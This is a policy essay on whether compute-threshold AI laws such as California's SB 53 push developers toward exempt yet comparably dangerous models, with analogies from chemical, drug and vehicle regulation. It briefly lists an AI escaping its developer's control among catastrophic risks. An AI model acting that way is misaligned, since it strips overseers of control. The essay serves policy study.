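# How narrowly targeted AI rules may shift development toward exempt but equally dangerous systems

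## What does it mean for a rule to push a technology toward exempt designs?

Many rules for a technology apply only to products with some measurable feature, such as chemicals with a certain structure or AI models above a certain size. A maker who finds such a rule costly can avoid it by building a product without the feature. If the replacement does as much harm as the original, the rule has done little to improve safety, and it may have made the danger harder to see.

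Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a related worry about artificial intelligence (AI) when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from very large models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

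Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, but one existed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal and had it search for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known agents, and others were new compounds with a predicted toxicity as high or higher. Someone would still have to make the molecules, but the case supports Newsom's point that a size limit can miss dangerous models.

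The MegaSyn experiment does not show that a size limit causes anyone to build small models, since it came before any government had adopted such a limit. Newsom objected to the bill's coverage and did not predict that it would move developers to small models. The claim that a rule moves developers toward whatever it leaves out needs its own evidence.

Critics of Newsom's veto thought his alternative was worse. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that governments have to regulate how developers build powerful systems, because nobody can enforce limits on how people later use them.

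A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. To answer opponents, legislators had dropped all general-purpose models below that threshold from the bill, according to the legislative analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). So the law has the gap he had objected to, and the gap is wider than in earlier drafts. He most likely accepted this because SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, mostly to publish safety plans and report incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

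### Why regulators use triggers

A trigger is the measurable property that brings a product, company or use under a rule. In SB 53 the main trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The harm legislators wanted to prevent is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But nobody can observe such an incident until it has happened, and experts disagree about how likely any given model is to cause one. If a rule applied to "models that will cause a catastrophe", developers and inspectors would have no way to check which models it covered.

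Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute as a stand-in for danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage if misused. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts, at almost no cost, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler concede that direct tests of a model's abilities track danger better, but those tests are harder to run and come later. They would therefore use compute as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation, then use that evaluation to choose each model's safeguards.

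California wrote similar criteria into law. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can know before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can verify it.

A developer who can predict that a training run will exceed a compute threshold can also work out how large a run will stay below it. Heim and Koessler respond that a model trained with less compute is generally less able, and so less risky, but they note that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. A developer may be able to recover the lost ability by other means, such as training the model on a stronger model's outputs or letting it compute for longer when it answers. The model would then be exempt from the duties but still pose most of the danger.

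### Four ways out of a rule

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would rather not be covered by SB 53. It has several options, which people often group together as loopholes.

A developer could redesign the model, cutting the training run to 9 × 10^25 operations and trying to make up the lost ability in other ways. The result is an exempt design, meaning a product without the feature that triggers the rule. This is lawful, and the product really is different.

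The company could relabel the work, training exactly the same model but recording it as two projects, one of 8 × 10^25 operations and one of 4 × 10^25. SB 53 addresses this by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It also addresses a similar workaround for revenue by including a company's affiliates in its total.

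Relocation means moving the activity to a place without the rule. New York and Illinois have laws modelled on California's, and both can apply to models trained elsewhere. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same wording. A company that moved its data center to Nevada would not escape these laws unless it also gave up its customers in those states.

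Finally, the company could break the law by training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reporting 9 × 10^25. The remedy for this is inspection and penalties. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

Only redesign changes the technology. Relabelling and illegal evasion change neither the model nor who controls it, and relocation only moves it. Legislators can counter relabelling with tighter definitions and evasion with enforcement, but neither step prevents redesign. Both may even encourage it, since a company that can no longer relabel its model or break the law has more reason to change the product.

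An outsider may struggle to tell whether a developer has redesigned a system or only relabelled it. SB 53 applies only to "foundation models", which learn from a broad data set, are meant for general output and can adapt to many tasks. A developer who trains a model on biology data alone has built something different, but one who trains on almost everything and calls the result a biology model has changed only the name.

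### Shift or drift?

Even a true redesign may have nothing to do with the rule. A rule-driven shift is a move to an exempt design that would not have happened without the rule. Background drift is technical change that would have happened anyway and leaves the rule covering less than its drafters intended. Both produce very capable models that fall below the rule's threshold.

Drift can be large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. The US government first adopted the 10^26 figure in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. If the nine-month rate held throughout, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, or one-twentieth as much. This could happen even if no developer had considered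 the law. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from research on earlier models, and I would not rely on the exact figure.

Increased spending on compute has the opposite effect. The same article reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the newest and largest models over time, even as models with any given level of ability come to need less compute and fall below it.

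Judging whether a rule caused a shift toward exempt designs requires asking what developers would have done without it. They already have commercial reasons to make small models, which cost less to run and answer faster. A strong small model that appears after a law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused the shift. Better evidence would be a change that only developers subject to the rule make after its adoption. An unusual concentration of models just below the rule's compute threshold would also help, since there is no technical reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. But many developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders might not be able to see such a concentration.

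### What "comparably dangerous" requires

A shift matters for safety only if the exempt system is about as dangerous as the one it replaces. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is a usable yardstick, with one adjustment. As written it refers only to models above the threshold, so an exempt model cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it can do. Without that condition, the definition covers three kinds of conduct that could lead to mass casualties or billion-dollar losses:

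- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

Any comparison of the danger posed by exempt and regulated systems must be about the same harm. MegaSyn might rival a large language model as an aid to chemical weapons but be useless for hacking. The comparison must also consider what each model adds beyond what is already public. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, and by that standard a small model that recites a textbook is not comparable to a large one that corrects a chemist's mistakes.

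How dangerous a system is also depends on its safeguards and who can access it. A weaker model that anyone can download and modify may be more dangerous than a stronger one available only through a monitored service. Equal scores on a general benchmark don't show that two systems are equally dangerous, though such scores are often the only evidence available.

Whether an exempt model counts as equally dangerous also depends on which regulated model it is compared with. An exempt model may fall well short of the strongest system of 2026 and still match the models that legislators had in mind when they set the threshold. The second comparison seems the fairer test of a rule, because it uses the level of danger that legislators thought worth regulating.

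### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Roughly 10,000 such chips would need a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because real training runs never keep chips at full speed.

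For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

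Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is well above 10^23, the figure the European Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. It is below 10^25, where the European Union (EU) presumes "systemic risk", and far below the 10^26 of the US state laws. The developer could train the model on almost 24 trillion tokens before it reached 10^25.

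Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute exceeds both EU thresholds but is only 38% of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. With the same data, the model would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold.

The formula leaves out compute used after the main training run, which counts under both the EU and the California rules. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% among the large models that they knew of. Including it doesn't change the result for the two models above. But a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP plus 14% is about 1.03 × 10^26, so a developer who wants to stay just below the 10^26 threshold has to count the later compute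 too.

### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
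| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| US federal testing framework | Closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability | Voluntary; final since August 2026 |

The state laws are similar by design. In March 2026, New York replaced its compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July and added outside audits. In all three states, a company with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties if its model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but a company of any size has none of these duties if all its models stay below that threshold.

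Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. This makes relocating within the United States less attractive. It also lets a developer avoid all three laws by keeping every training run below 10^26 FLOP, though a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would still face the EU's systemic-risk duties.

The federal framework's trigger is instead based on what a model can do. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that benchmark results on cybersecurity and hacking determine which models qualify. As of August, American models that anyone can download were exempt. Ramkumar's sources also warned that companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. A vague trigger is harder to design around than a compute figure,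 but it is also harder for developers to apply in advance and for outsiders to check. In early September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework.

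## What happened when harmful substances were banned one at a time?

Governments have banned chemicals and drugs by name for decades, so there is far more evidence about how makers respond to such rules than there is for AI. Makers often switched to a close chemical relative that the rule did not cover. Toxicologists call the switch a regrettable substitution when the replacement is similarly or more harmful. The best-known cases drew attention because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is, but they show fairly clearly how it arises.

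### Bisphenol A

Most cash registers print receipts on thermal paper, whose coating darkens where the printer heats it. The coating contains a chemical called a developer, which for years was usually bisphenol A (BPA). BPA disrupts hormones and may damage fertility, and cashiers handle receipts all day. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2235* (2016) therefore banned thermal paper containing 0.02% or more BPA by weight after January 2, 2020. It set no limit for bisphenol S (BPS), a similar molecule that also works as a developer.

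Regulators knew that paper makers might switch to BPS. A French notice, INERIS's *Restriction of bisphenol A in thermal papers* (2017), mentioned that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) was to survey BPS use for this reason, since BPS might have the same effects on health. The results are in ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), given here in thousands of tonnes of paper sold in the EU:

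| Developer in the paper | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 247 | 237 | 237 | 136 |
| BPS | 64 | 75 | 104 | 187 |
| Other | 115 | 141 | 150 | 154 |
| Total | 427 | 452 | 491 | 477 |

Sales of BPA paper hardly changed for two years after the EU adopted the rule, then fell by 43% in the last year before the deadline. That year, sales of BPS paper rose by 83,000 tonnes, about four-fifths of the fall in BPA paper. The timing makes the rule by far the most likely cause. Shoppers do not choose their receipts, so consumer pressure is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change, and if BPS had been cheaper, paper makers would probably have switched earlier. ECHA expected sales of BPS paper to reach 307,000 tonnes in 2022, even if a quarter of the remaining BPA paper switched to chemicals other than BPS.

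The evidence against BPS came later. In ECHA's *Agreement of the Member State Committee on the identification of 4,4’-sulphonyldiphenol* (2022), representatives of the EU countries agreed that BPS is toxic for reproduction and disrupts hormones. BPS disturbed the reproductive cycle of female rodents and reduced the number of embryos that implanted, and it affected sperm counts in zebrafish. These animal results put BPS in the same legal category as BPA but don't show that the two are equally potent.

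Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020, and most of the market switched to other chemicals. According to *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* (2023), BPA's share of the paper sampled fell from 82% in 2013–14 to 11% in 2021, while Pergafast 201, a less toxic non-bisphenol developer, reached 60%. So a workable alternative existed, but the EU's paper makers mostly chose not to use it while BPS was still legal. Even in Switzerland, BPS's share rose from 3% to 19%, although selling paper containing it was now illegal.

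The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped authorizing BPA plastics in baby bottles in July 2012, after manufacturers had already abandoned them. A later update to FDA's *Bisphenol A (BPA)* (2010) gives this abandonment as the reason and says safety played no part in the decision. Product Safety Letter's *FDA Clears Industry-Requested BPA ‘Ban’* (2012) reported that the chemical industry's trade association had asked for the change because state bans had left the public confused about whether bottles contained BPA. State laws and worried parents therefore explain more of this switch than the federal rule does. Consumer pressure, like a narrow ban, still left manufacturers free to use similar chemicals. Samuels, in *BPA-free Does Not Mean Bisphenol-free*, points out that products truthfully labeled "BPA-free" probably contain BPS or another bisphenol.

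Urine tests give some idea of the net effect. *Determining EDC exposure*, an article on measuring hormone-disrupting chemicals, reproduces averages for American women from a national health survey. BPA fell from 2.8 micrograms per gram of creatinine (a correction for how dilute the urine is) in 2003–04 to 1.2 in 2015–16, when BPS was about 0.5. Even if the women had no BPS at the start, their combined exposure to the two fell by more than a third. More recent samples look less encouraging. *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities* describes a group of rural residents who all had detectable BPS, while about half had detectable BPA.

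*Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* (Rodriguez Martin, Gilles and colleagues, 2023) pooled 29 sets of European bisphenol measurements, mostly from adult women. BPA fell and BPS rose, both significantly. The third common bisphenol, bisphenol F, rose in the typical woman until about 2015 and then declined. The study did not test whether the restrictions caused these trends.

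Some newer rules cover a group of bisphenols. Washington State's 2023 ban on bisphenol linings in drink cans applies to any chemical with "two phenol rings connected by a single linker atom". That definition includes BPS and bisphenol F, but Samuels notes that it excludes BADGE, which has a similar structure and similar health effects. Switzerland's 2025 ban on hazardous bisphenols in food packaging leaves out bisphenols M and P, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Switzerland bans BPA and other hazardous bisphenols in food contact materials*.

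### PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and oil. Manufacturers use them in firefighting foam, textiles and food packaging. Most hardly break down in nature, and researchers have linked exposure to immune, liver and thyroid problems. The two best studied, PFOA and PFOS, have chains of eight carbon atoms.

Governments dealt with these chemicals one at a time. The EU restricted PFOS in 2006, and the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants, added PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. The main American producers had already stopped making each chemical by the time the treaty covered it. Under pressure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and eight companies phased out PFOA between 2006 and 2015 in a voluntary EPA program. The eight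 companies met the program's goals partly by developing other PFAS, such as GenX, ADONA and products with six-carbon chains, according to *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution* by Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues.

The replacements have spread far from the factories. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, a 2026 study of pilot whales in the North Atlantic found that levels of the banned PFAS had fallen by more than 60%, while levels of the newer PFAS were still rising.

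It is less clear for the newer chemicals than for BPS whether they are as harmful as the ones they replaced. Dosunmu and colleagues write that many of them persist and spread much as PFOA and PFOS do, but build up less in living things and are less toxic. Manufacturers often have to use more of them to get the same performance, which offsets some of that gain. Good safety data exist for only a few. At least one substitute, PFHxS, was harmful enough that the Stockholm Convention added it to its global list in 2022.

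Dosunmu and colleagues attribute the choice of such close relatives to how the laws worked. Regulators had to build a case against each substance separately. Seventeen years passed between the EU's first PFOS restriction and the 2023 proposal to restrict the whole family, so a company could expect many years of sales from a relative not yet under review. The law also required little information about the replacement. The EU gives a company a registration number once it has paid and filed a complete dossier, and evaluates the substance later, if at all. New chemicals start out in small volumes, and at those volumes long-term toxicity studies are expensive and usually missing.

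American law was more lenient still. When the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect in the 1970s, it presumed that about 62,000 chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA had to prove otherwise. The voluntary phase-outs bound only the companies that joined, and after 3M withdrew, other producers took over the manufacture of PFOS itself. Short deadlines mattered too, because a company with little time to change its product tends to choose whatever most resembles the old one. This reading of the history is plausible, but Dosunmu and colleagues do not measure how much each feature contributed.

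Pressure from regulators probably explains most of the move away from PFOA and PFOS. Cost and performance cannot explain it, because both chemicals have eight-carbon chains, the best length for most surface treatments. Lawsuits against DuPont and the discovery of PFOS in human blood must also have contributed. In the United States, the companies switched without a ban, so the threat of a rule was enough to cause a shift.

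### Flame retardants

Fire regulations made flame retardants necessary even as individual retardants were banned. From the 1970s, the regulations required makers to test components such as sofa foam with an open flame. Components could pass only if they contained chemical flame retardants, according to *Regrettable replacements*, an account from NCCEH, a Canadian public health center. A maker who gave up one retardant therefore had to find another.

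The first generation of flame retardants included PCBs and PBBs, which scientists identified as carcinogens in the 1970s and 1980s. Makers replaced them with PBDEs, which turned out in the 1990s to disrupt hormones, and then with organophosphates, many of which also disrupt hormones. A 2003 California law banned products containing more than 0.1% of a PBDE mixture called pentaBDE. Furniture makers quickly switched to two organophosphates, TCEP and TDCIPP, which California now lists as carcinogens. In Europe, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues looked at four breakdown products of organophosphate retardants in children's urine and found no clear overall trend, with some rising and others falling.

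In this case, regulation explains almost all of the sequence. Customers did not want flame retardants in their sofas, and leaving them out would have saved money. Manufacturers kept using them to pass the fire test, and each ban only affected which chemical they used.

California broke the cycle in 2013 by changing its flammability test for furniture. Furniture now has to resist smoldering, as from a dropped cigarette, and makers can achieve that with less flammable fabrics and a barrier layer over the foam. The federal government adopted the same standard in 2020. Mongabay reports on a study in which flame retardant levels in the body halved in about 1.4 years among people who replaced their old furniture, compared with 2.6 to 5.2 years among people who kept it. This is good evidence of lower exposure. The chemist Arlene Blum called it proof that the new standard improves health, but the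 study did not measure illness, and people who buy new sofas may differ in other ways.

Some scientists want to go further and assess flame retardants as a class. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, objects that the chemicals differ too much. It cites a 2019 report from the US National Academies, which concluded that they "cannot be evaluated as a single class". But the same report recommended a class approach, with smaller subclasses where the chemicals are too diverse to assess together.

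### Flavored e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes needed FDA authorization to be sold in the United States, but for years the agency let unauthorized ones stay on the market. In January 2020 it announced that it would act first mainly against cartridge-based products in flavors other than tobacco or menthol. That description fit Juul, the brand most popular with teenagers, but not disposable devices, which are sold prefilled and thrown away when empty. Unauthorized disposables were still illegal, and the FDA could still pursue any product aimed at minors, but companies selling disposables faced less risk of enforcement.

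In the 2019 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 27.5% of high school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month, and only 2.4% of those users mainly used disposables. A year later, 19.6% of students had used an e-cigarette in the past month, and 26.5% of those users mainly used disposables. As a share of all students, disposable use rose from about 0.7% to 5.2%, which offset a little over a third of the roughly 12-percentage-point fall in use of other devices. Disposables gave teenagers the same addictive drug, often in the sweet flavors that the FDA wanted to remove.

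The policy cannot have caused all of this. Students took the 2020 survey between mid-January and mid-March, and enforcement began only on February 6. Juul had already withdrawn its fruit flavors in October 2019 and mint in November, while the federal government was considering a flavor ban, and Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December. Disposables were also cheap and easy to hide. Later surveys suggest that the exemption mattered, since disposables were the main device of more than half of young users every year from 2021 to 2024. Total e-cigarette use among high school students had fallen to 7.8% by 2024.

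The next shift is easier to attribute to regulation. A 2009 law gave the FDA authority over products "made or derived from tobacco". In July 2020 the agency told Puff Bar, a leading disposable e-cigarette brand, to take its flavored devices off the market. Puff Bar returned in early 2021 with nicotine made in a laboratory, which it said the definition didn't cover. Synthetic nicotine cost more and had the same effect on the user, so there was little reason to use it other than to avoid the law and to market products as "tobacco-free". Congress closed the gap in March 2022 by extending the definition to nicotine from any source. Some makers have since turned to 6-methylnicotine, a related molecule that they argue is not nicotine.

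### Opioids and cannabinoids

American drug law lists most banned substances individually, and chemists can get around each ban by slightly changing the molecule. A 1986 law also covers drugs that are "substantially similar" to the most tightly controlled ones, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity case by case.

Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the main drug in cannabis, went through several generations as the US banned them. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned five, including JWH-018, in March 2011, and Congress banned several structural classes in 2012. XLR-11, which spread that same year, fell outside those classes because it has a different chemical group in place of one part of JWH-018. Health officials soon linked it to cases of sudden kidney injury, and the DEA banned it in 2013. Shops sold these products openly as legal highs, and legality was much of their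 appeal, so the bans are the obvious explanation for the constant changes of formula.

The DEA tried a broader definition for fentanyl, a powerful opioid. In February 2018 it temporarily banned all "fentanyl-related substances", and Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The definition covers any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing a particular ring with another. According to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl*, China had listed fentanyl and eleven of its analogues in 1996 and later added others. In May 2019 China also banned the whole class.

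Direct shipments of fentanyl from China collapsed. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that customs officers seized over 116 kilograms of fentanyl from such shipments in 2017 and less than 200 grams in 2019. China's ban was in force for only the last eight months of that period, so other causes must have contributed. Fentanyl still became omnipresent in North American street drugs after 2019, because much of the production had moved to Mexican criminal groups, which made pills using ingredients and equipment from China.

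At about the same time, a different family of opioids, the nitazenes, began to spread. A Swiss drug company developed them as painkillers in the late 1950s, but no country ever approved them. They are structurally unrelated to fentanyl, so even a broad definition of fentanyl-related substances doesn't cover them. Isotonitazene was the first to become widespread, in 2019, in Europe, Canada and the United States, according to *Nitazenes*. Some nitazenes appear to be stronger than fentanyl, though there are few data on humans. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* notes that governments had reported 34 variants to the United Nations by February 2026. By then, deaths and hospital admissions were rising in several regions.

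Papers differ in how firmly they link the fentanyl bans to the appearance of new opioids. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* states that restrictions on fentanyl led to nitazenes. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* says only that class-wide bans in the United States and China "have been associated with" new opioids of other types. *Old Drugs and New Challenges* suggests that as authorities banned more fentanyl analogues, underground chemists searched old pharmacology papers for ideas. All three papers present these claims as background and do not test them.

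The class bans probably explain why chemists looking for a new opioid chose nitazenes over another fentanyl analogue. The dates fit, and the choice of a forgotten family just outside the new definitions looks deliberate. But the bans explain much less of the later spread, since many users took nitazenes unknowingly after dealers had mixed them into something else or sold them under another name. Nitazenes had also surfaced before, in Moscow in 1998 and in Utah in 2003, and a very potent drug attracts smugglers whatever its legal status because a small package holds many doses. In North America, there was also no shortage of fentanyl for nitazenes to make up.

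## What happened when rules capped a number or spared a class of product?

When a government bans a chemical, it can take years to learn whether the replacement does as much harm. Car rules are easier to study because regulators record the weight, size and fuel use of every model on sale, so economists can measure which feature a manufacturer changed and by how much. Arms treaties offer only a few cases and much less detailed data, but they show how governments use an exemption when competing with each other.

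### Cars that count as trucks

The United States has had fuel-economy standards since the 1970s, with a weaker one for light trucks than for passenger cars. In model year 2005, according to the trade news site Just Auto, a manufacturer's cars had to average at least 27.5 miles per gallon and its trucks at least 21. A truck that just met its standard burned 31% more fuel per mile than a car that just met its own.

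Because the standards apply to fleet averages, moving one model from the car class to the truck class can raise the averages of both fleets. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of sedans at 30 mpg, wagons at 24 mpg and pickups at 19 mpg. If the wagons count as cars, the cars average 26.7 mpg (regulators average fuel used per mile, so the result is slightly below 27) and the trucks average 19, so both fleets miss the 2005 standards. If the company alters the wagons just enough to count as trucks, the cars average 30 mpg and the trucks 21.2, and both fleets comply even though no vehicle uses less fuel.

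Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small wagon, counted as a truck, and its good fuel economy raised the average for Chrysler's trucks, as WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* explains. Its seats folded flat to make a cargo floor, and Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003) reported that environmental groups regarded features like this as a way to qualify for the weaker standard.

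Subaru's Outback is a clearer case. A vehicle can qualify as a truck if it has four-wheel drive and passes four of five tests of ground clearance. Subaru officials said the new Outback passed mostly because it had 1.1 inches of extra clearance. *A Truck-sized Loophole* (Chavan, 2004) quotes the complaint that new vehicles were less efficient on average than new vehicles had been two decades earlier, despite better technology.

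The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, later found signs of the same practice across the industry. Among off-road "trucks" from model year 2024 that passed exactly four of the five tests, 98.9% failed the one for approach angle, which determines how steep an obstacle the front of a vehicle can meet without hitting it (NHTSA, 2025). The minimum is 28 degrees, but some manufacturers had gone as low as 14 to reduce air resistance. High clearance further back is of little use if the front of the vehicle can't get over the obstacle. NHTSA concluded that manufacturers had added the other clearances solely to get these vehicles into the truck class. The agency was arguing for looser standards at the time and had an interest in blaming the old rules for distorting the market, but the angles come from manufacturers' own reports and specifications.

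The rule clearly affected the design of particular models, but its role in Americans' move from cars to trucks is much harder to determine. Light trucks rose from 19.3% of the market in 1975 to 64.7% in model year 2024. NHTSA argues that the two standards led manufacturers to almost stop making station wagons and to sell minivans and crossovers instead, but it acknowledges that multiple factors probably contributed. Many buyers simply like tall vehicles, and nobody knows how many people would have bought something smaller without the rule.

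Starting with model year 2011, NHTSA reclassified small SUVs with two-wheel drive as cars but kept four-wheel-drive versions of the same SUVs as trucks. The Department of Energy counted nearly 1.1 million vehicles that changed class that year, or 9.4% of sales. In 2025 NHTSA proposed tightening the definition of a truck again. It would drop one of the clearance tests, require vehicles to pass all four of the others, and stop treating a foldable third row of seats as a sign of a truck. A vehicle could instead qualify based on how much it can carry and tow.

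The final rule, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), changes how vehicles are classified as cars or trucks but also weakens the standards. NHTSA expects an average of about 34.9 mpg by 2031, compared with 50.4 under the previous rules, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). Congress had already cut the fines for missing the standards to zero in July 2025. Without fines, manufacturers have much less reason to design cars to qualify as trucks, however the rule defines the two classes.

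### Weight steps in Japan

Japan bases a car's fuel-economy target on its weight, and the target falls in steps as weight rises. Under the early-2000s standard, the target was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at exactly 1,520. A manufacturer with a car slightly below that step could lower its target by 19% by adding a few kilograms. Adding more weight didn't lower the target again until the next step, at 1,770 kilograms.

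In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) used these steps to find how many cars had gained weight because of the rule. They looked for bunching, an unusual concentration of products just past a threshold, on the side with lighter regulation. Without the rule, the number of models should vary smoothly with weight, since engineers would have no reason to prefer 1,520 kilograms to 1,500.

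Ito and Sallee sorted new models into groups 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps. They used the curve to estimate how many models would have weighed, say, 1,520 to 1,530 kilograms without the rule, and counted any models above that number as excess. Ito and Sallee assumed that each excess model had started out in the weight class just below, and adjusted the curve to keep the total number of models the same. They then estimated the added weight from where the lower class had fewer models than the curve predicted. Some cars may have moved up more than one class, which would make these estimates too low.

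Here are their results for five of the steps between 2001 and 2008:

| Step (kg) | Target below and above the step (km per liter) | Models at the step, compared with the number expected | Average weight added (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 17.9 → 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 → 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 → 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 → 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 |
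| 2,020 | 8.9 → 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 |

In 2009 Japan introduced a new standard with narrower steps at different weights, and the concentrations of models moved to the new steps. Engineering or customers' tastes can't easily explain that move, so it is strong evidence, though not proof, that the rules caused the shift.

About 10% of models had gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight. Heavier cars use more fuel, so the added weight worked against the rule's purpose. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimated that the extra weight in each year's new cars would cause 103 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes, a loss they valued at about $1 billion. This estimate is rougher than the bunching results because it relies on another study's estimate of how weight affects fatal accidents.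 It also assumes that the altered models sold as well as the others, since the data don't include sales.

Heavy cars are more expensive to bring up to a common target. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, a weight-based standard did better than a single target without trading, even after counting the cost of the added weight. A single target did better still when manufacturers who found compliance cheap could sell credits to those who found it expensive.

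Economists developed the method to study income tax, and it can be used wherever records give exact figures, including the size of firms and the performance of computer chips.

### Size-based standards in the United States

The early American fuel economy standards set the same mpg target for all cars, and manufacturers responded partly by making cars smaller and lighter, which put their occupants at greater risk in a crash. To discourage this, NHTSA tied the target to a vehicle's footprint, the rectangle between its four wheels, starting in model year 2011. Larger vehicles now have lower targets. The targets follow a smooth line instead of steps, so there is no threshold at which to look for bunching.

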